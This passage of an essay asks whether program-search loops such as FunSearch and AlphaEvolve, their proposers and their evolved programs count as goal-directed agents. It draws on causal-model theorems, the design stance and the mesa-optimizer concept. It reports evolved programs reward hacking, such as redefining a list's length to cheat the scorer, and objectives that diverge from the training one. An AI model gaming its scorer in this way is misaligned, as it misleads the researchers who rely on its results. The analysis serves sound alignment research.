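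Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a version of the claim that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned how its environment works. Their agent sees part of its environment and makes a decision, and its utility depends on both the environment and the decision. They change the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or shifting its value, and tell the agent what has changed. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change and every random mixture of such changes, the causal relations among all the variables that affect its utility can be reconstructed from its choices. The proof covers almost all decision problems of this type, except a few with finely balanced numbers.

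The proof works by finding the point at which an agent switches its bet. Suppose the agent bets on whether scorer A or scorer B is in force, and A is normally in force with an unknown probability a. The tester announces that they will impose A with probability q and otherwise change nothing. The chance of A is then q + (1 − q)a, and an optimal agent switches its bet from B to A when this reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.2, the tester can infer that a is 0.375, a fact about the environment that the tester didn't give the agent.

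Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose utility is within δ of the best possible. Its choices yield an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

A loop that recovers from many changes doesn't necessarily contain a causal model. Richens and Everitt's agent has to respond using only what it already knows and a description of the change. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a different treatment, and who can't experiment on them to learn its effects. A loop that searches again after each change does the equivalent of experimenting. The ladder's blind loop, which consists of a coin toss and a comparison, can find the best program under any scorer with a single peak. It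 gets its information from new evaluations, so it doesn't need a model to predict them.

Another reason the theorem doesn't cover replacing the scorer is that Richens and Everitt don't consider changes to the agent's utility. A new chip that alters how fast programs run would fit better. A tester could describe the chip to a frozen proposer and ask for one fast program, with no evaluations to guide it. Even this doesn't quite fit, because the theorem covers only decisions, such as a diagnosis, that don't affect utility through changes to the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction.

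Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the world. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n stages, and it achieves each one at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, a tester can recover an estimate from the agent's choices with an error of at most

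√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. On the icy ladder, where the software swaps three offers out of four, one way might require at most 70 of the next 100 offers to be swapped, and the other more than 70. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the more likely one, so its choices as the threshold of 70 is varied give an estimate of the true swap rate. With δ = 0.1, the formula puts the estimate within 0.20 of the true rate of 0.75 if the agent can handle goals of 11 stages, and within 0.06 if it can handle 101.

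This theorem applies to the ladder only when the ladder's selector is switched off. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is impossible if the selector never accepts a worse program. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random, whereas FunSearch's proposer sees two programs and samples its answer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes these assumptions, and the only goals the agent must handle are ones that combine two alternatives.

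Long goals are still essential, because Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect success at goals the agent must achieve with its next action reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. FunSearch's proposer is in much the same position, since it writes one function per prompt and doesn't have to plan the next one. It may still have learned a great deal about how code behaves from its training on code, but its success in the loop doesn't prove this.

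## The case that neither the loop nor the proposer is an agent

Even when its proposer only tosses a coin, the ladder's loop gives a different answer when the scorer changes, achieves 4 bits of optimization, and climbs back after a tester moves it down the row. A skeptic could object that if coin tosses and a comparison are enough to pass these tests, passing is weak evidence of a goal, and perhaps nothing in an ordinary program search has one.

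### A stricter standard

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists mean much more by "goal-directed" than they do. Richard Ngo, for example, listed six properties of a goal-directed system in 2020: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility.

A self-aware system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior has effects. A system that plans compares many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. Consequentialism here means choosing a plan for the value of its outcomes, not the ethical theory of the same name. Scale is how distant in space and time those outcomes can be and still affect the choice. A coherent system works as a whole toward the plan it judges best, and a flexible one changes its plan when circumstances change.

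The table applies the list to a loop like FunSearch, to a frozen proposer that the loop calls once per candidate, and to a persistent agent that works through the whole search, as in AgenticEvolve. These are rough judgments, and Kenton and colleagues note that every property is open to interpretation.

| Property | Loop | Frozen proposer | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | No | Possible, but the task doesn't need it | Some |
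| Planning | No | Within one program | Across many experiments |
| Consequentialism | Yes, using measured results | Disputed | Yes |
| Scale | One score at a time | One answer | One search |
| Coherence | Partial | Within one answer | Mostly |
| Flexibility | Partial | Disputed | Yes |

The loop meets the criteria for agency poorly. Its database contains programs and scores but no description of the loop itself. It never compares sequences of changes, so the ladder's selector rejects a lower-scoring program even if further changes to it would produce a far better one. The loop does choose programs by their outcomes, but only after the scorer has measured them. It is only partly coherent, because the selector applies the same standard throughout but the proposer often restores code that it deleted earlier.

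A frozen proposer may have learned much about language models and program search from its training text, but it doesn't need that knowledge to write the next function. It can plan the structure of one function, particularly if it reasons before answering, but it can't plan what it will do in later calls. Whether it is flexible depends on whether responding to new scores in a prompt counts as adapting. Its result on the causal test is disputed for the same reason.

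Planning and flexibility change most if the proposer is a persistent agent. It can suspect a weakness in a program, run an experiment to check, and drop the idea if the result is bad. Its record of earlier attempts also gives it some information about itself and its effects. The scale of its goal needn't grow, since the task doesn't require it to care about anything after the search ends. The case against agency is therefore much stronger for FunSearch than for AgenticEvolve.

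The list may also be too strict. A mouse looking for cheese doesn't compare long plans or weigh distant effects, yet few people would deny that it wants the cheese. All six properties come in degrees, so a skeptic who relies on them has to decide how much of each is enough.

Kenton and colleagues defend their weaker definition for a narrower purpose, which is to separate what a system is trying to affect from what its decisions affect incidentally. They argue that only a system that would adapt can be trying to affect something. If they are right, a system that fails the causal test has no aim, but one that passes may still be very simple. The coin-tossing loop then has a goal only in a minimal sense, and calling it an agent without further explanation would mislead most people.

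### Predicting the loop from its design

Besides the physical and intentional stances, Dennett describes a *design stance*, in which people predict what a thing will do from what its makers built it to do. Most people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works or imagining that it wants to wake them. A skeptic could say that people can predict program search in the same way, because its designers built it to return high-scoring programs and it does.

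Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside, so their calculation must treat everything as either a device or an agent. Adding a third explanation is easy on the ladder, and it greatly changes the result for the loop. Earlier, their test gave the finished loop a 0.96 probability of being an agent, with likelihoods of 0.089 for the agent explanation and 0.004 for the device explanation.

The design explanation is "it returns whichever program its scorer ranks highest". With the same allowance for errors as the agent model, it predicts the results under both scorers with a likelihood of 1/3. If the three explanations start with equal weight,

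P(agent) = 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.333 + 0.004) = 0.21,

and the probability of the design explanation is 0.78.

The design explanation ends up more probable because someone who has read the manual needs to consider only one purpose, while the agent explanation has its probability spread over four goals. If "high score" is the only goal on the list, the two explanations have the same likelihood, and each ends up with a probability just under 0.5. No number of ordinary runs could then distinguish them, because a loop built to find high scores and a loop that wants high scores would return the same programs.

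The bug that gives program 3 a score of 100 is more informative. A run that stops at program 3 fits the goal of a high score, while a run that starts at program 5 and goes to program 15 fits the user's purpose if the user wants large numbers. Neither explanation predicts both results. An observer who knows only that the selector's job is to keep the better of two neighbors predicts both. So on the ladder, the design stance works best when the observer applies it to the parts.

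The design stance can also explain a proposer that seems to follow the score. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and FunSearch's prompts put the worse function before the better one, so a model that only continued the pattern would often write an improvement. On the ladder, it would propose program 8 after seeing 6 and 7, and program 6 after seeing 8 and 7, just as a proposer that used the scores would.

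A tester could distinguish continuing the pattern from seeking a high score by listing the better program first and stating this order in the prompt. Under scorer A, the prompt would show program 7 and then program 6. A proposer that continues the pattern would move down the row, while one that seeks a high score would move up to program 8. This experiment would take little effort to run on a real language model, although the model would also have to understand the note about the order.

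The design stance works only if somebody knows what a system is for and the system works as intended. The ladder's designer chose every rule, but nobody chose how a language model would respond to a page of scored programs, because that response came out of training. If we can predict that response from a goal but not from a design document, the intentional stance is useful for the proposer even if it adds nothing for the selector.

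Dennett's followers would also question what the skeptic has shown. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his account for people working on AI safety, advises them to stop debating whether the systems they build will "be agents". On this view, "neither is an agent" can mean only that other descriptions predict the behavior of the loop and the proposer better than describing them as agents does. That may be true of FunSearch but false of a system with a more capable proposer.

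### Whether the goal belongs to the people

A skeptic could accept that program search involves a goal but attribute that goal to whoever wrote the scorer. Kenton and colleagues conclude something similar about the thermostat, which they say counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. They admit that having to consider this process may seem inconvenient, but they think it should often be considered when trying to detect goal-directed behavior.

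*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what people contribute. In the study, 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe had access to AlphaEvolve for three months. They worked on problems of their own choosing and created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. Every experiment needs a description of the problem, a starting program and a scorer that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. A language-model assistant drafts all three from a plain description, and the user can test them briefly before starting a full search.

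The mathematicians rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They often began with short exploratory runs, looked at the results, changed the set-up and started again, and only later let a search continue for days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this *intentmaking*, the process of discovering and refining a goal by trying to get a system to achieve it.

In one case, the scorer changed during a discussion while the mathematician's goal stayed the same. The mathematician wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a higher-dimensional space) as possible. AlphaEvolve soon found the easy solutions and then stalled, because the score did not reflect progress toward a better one. The mathematician asked whether a score of 5.1 could represent six hyperplanes that were nearly five. Another option was to reward solutions that sliced most of the edges, but the mathematician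 warned that a 99 percent solution might look very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but would still favor complete ones.

People also had to correct the search when it exploited a loophole. One evolved program defined its own kind of list and redefined "length" for it. Bäuerle and colleagues had built a checker that looked for known loopholes before each search. This helped, but new ones still appeared. One participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

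These results fit the comparison with the thermostat well. Once the ladder's user notices that a bug made the loop return program 3, she can fix the scorer and run the search again. She and the loop together adapt in order to get large numbers, whereas the loop alone would go on returning program 3.

The comparison between the loop and a thermostat is less convincing when the effects of the programs change than when the scorer is replaced, which might seem no more impressive than turning the thermostat's dial. Suppose the scorer measures running time on a real chip, as in the search for encryption code that Gorantala and colleagues ran, and someone installs a new chip on which different code is fast. A new run of the same loop could find that code, and so reach the same result in a new way, without anyone rewriting the scorer. A thermostat whose heater had started to cool the room would keep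 turning the heater on until a designer changed how it worked.

We also can't attribute every goal that the search appears to pursue to the people involved, since none of them wanted a list with a false length. Bäuerle and colleagues recommend thinking of AlphaEvolve as a scientific instrument, like an electron microscope, rather than an autonomous assistant, but they also describe it as "goal-oriented" and prone to reward hacking. A microscope can produce misleading images, but it doesn't produce more of them because they look like discoveries. A search loop builds on whatever scores well, so a loophole that raises the score will tend to spread.

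Some of the mathematicians worked out what they wanted only after seeing what the search produced, so the goal didn't simply pass from them to the machine. The study wasn't designed to find out who has the goal. Its participants also faced no strict limits on computing, so they could easily revise a scorer and start over. Someone who could run only one search would have much less chance to correct the scorer.

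### The comparison with natural selection

Biologists and philosophers have debated a similar question about evolution, which produces well-adapted organisms that nobody planned. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of talking about agents in biology. The first treats an evolved organism as the agent. For example, a biologist might say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from herbivores, although a cactus has no thoughts. The second treats natural selection as the agent, as if it were trying to produce fitter organisms.

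Okasha thinks the first way of talking is often justified, but the second often goes too far and causes confusion. He defends the first with the idea of *unity of purpose*. An organism's traits mostly evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's own fitness, so it makes sense to describe them as serving that goal. Sometimes this unity breaks down. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, which are inherited separately from the main chromosomes, make the plant male-sterile. This helps those genes spread, but it isn't a goal of the plant.

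Describing natural selection as an agent suggests that it reliably maximizes fitness. Okasha concludes that no general theoretical argument supports this. Selection does maximize fitness in some mathematical models, but they depend on assumptions that don't always hold. Deciding whether a trait is an adaptation therefore requires evidence about that trait.

By the same reasoning, the evolved program would be a better candidate for an agent than the loop that produced it. But although Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "mimics natural selection", it differs in a way that matters here, because its changes to programs are not random. The language model bases these changes on the syntax of the code and the logic of the parent programs, and can also use the user's expert advice. In nature, mutations don't become more likely because an organism needs them.

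The scorer is an even larger difference, because nothing in nature scores organisms to determine which ones reproduce. An organism's fitness depends on how it lives and breeds and on what other organisms do, so nobody can reverse it and leave everything else the same, as a tester can with a program's score. The loop can also store its best program forever, whereas a species can lose a useful trait.

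These differences make the case for a goal stronger for the loop than for natural selection. That case rests mostly on the scorer and the selector, since the ladder's loop passes the causal test even with random changes. The loop still doesn't find the highest score on every problem, so Okasha's warning about maximization applies to program search too. A researcher has to show that a particular loop reaches high scores on a particular problem.

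A loop can also lack unity of purpose. AlphaEvolve can optimize several measures at once. Suppose the ladder's selector uses both scorers and accepts a program only if it improves one score without lowering the other. Every step up gains a point under A and loses one under B, so the selector rejects every proposed program and the run stays where it started. Adding the scores doesn't help, because the total is 15 for every program. The loop has a direction again only if the user decides that one score matters more, which gives the skeptic another reason to attribute the goal to the user.

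Program search may contain something like the plant's selfish genes. If one of the strange comments in Kramár and colleagues' probe designs made the proposer more likely to copy it, the comment could spread through the database while contributing nothing to the search.

Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle as much as Okasha wants. People have conflicting aims and are still agents, so an agent must be able to have some disunity, and it is unclear how much would disqualify an organism or a loop. He also thinks that biologists should move from one level to another only if they need to. In one species of fire ant, workers with a certain gene kill queens that lack it. A biologist could say that the gene is eliminating its rival, but could also describe the worker as the agent. Similarly, in program search, being able to describe the loop as an agent is a poor reason to do so if an account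 of its user and its parts explains as much.

*Biological agency* takes skepticism further and rejects the idea that organisms' agency is an important phenomenon for evolutionary biology to study. It mainly argues against the claim that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain agency. The tests for program search don't depend on that claim. A loop could pass all of them even if its designers understood every line of its code, so a complete mechanical explanation wouldn't by itself show that the loop had no goal.

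### Search inside the evolved program

Okasha prefers to treat evolved things as agents rather than the process that made them, and here the evolved thing is the program. Some evolved programs, such as AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula, are poor candidates for agency, but the programs from its *search mode* are much better.

A search-mode program looks for a good mathematical object within a time limit, and its score is that of the best object it finds. Georgiev and colleagues adopted this method because calling a language model is slow and expensive, while checking one object often takes little computation. In search mode, one call can produce a program that checks millions of objects. Each new program also starts from the best object found so far, so the loop evolves programs that are good at making improvements.

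In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. If one optimizer produces another, they call the first the *base optimizer* and the second a *mesa-optimizer*. Their main concern is a training process that produces a neural network with its own objective. That objective may differ from the training objective, because different objectives can lead to the same behavior during training.

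AlphaEvolve's loop fits their description of a base optimizer, and a search-mode program fits their description of a mesa-optimizer. Finding the program's objective should be easier in code than in a neural network's weights, but it may still be difficult. Georgiev and colleagues report that search-mode programs are hard to interpret, and the mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues studied sometimes faced programs more than 1,000 lines long.

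Changing the scorer can help reveal what an evolved program searches for. Suppose the ladder's sixteen positions stand for mathematical objects instead of programs, and a search under scorer A could return any of three programs. The "stored answer" program outputs object 15. The "built-in scorer" program starts at object 7 and climbs, using a copy of scorer A in its own code. The "supplied scorer" program also starts at object 7 but uses whichever scorer the tester provides.

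| Evolved program | Scorer A | Scorer B | Constant scorer | Scorer A without object 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 15 | 15 | 15 | No valid answer |
| Built-in scorer | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Supplied scorer | 15 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Only the program with the supplied scorer passes the causal test for having a high score as its goal. The program with the built-in scorer is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but its objective is a large number. Under scorer B, it searches just as effectively but finds the worst object. The selector can't prevent this, because all three programs earn the same score under scorer A and the loop could return any of them.

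The program with the built-in scorer and the program with the stored answer both return object 15 every time, even when the tester changes the scorer, so that test can't tell them apart. Removing object 15 can, because the program with the built-in scorer searches and finds the next-best object, while the other has no other answer to return. A tester who wants to know what an evolved program is directed at should therefore both change the scorer and block the program's usual answer.

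The loop could still have a goal even if the evolved program contains an optimizer. Georgiev and colleagues report that the final object is often the work of several specialized programs run in sequence. Programs that search broadly tend to do well at first, while later ones make small refinements to an already good object. The loop, rather than any one of these programs, carries the search from beginning to end by storing the best object and selecting programs that can improve it.

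The evolved program also does poorly by the strict standard. It may compare outcomes very efficiently, but it stops when its time runs out and needs no understanding of itself or of anything beyond the objects it compares. A skeptic who rejects the loop for lacking most of Ngo's six properties would have to reject the evolved program for the same reason.
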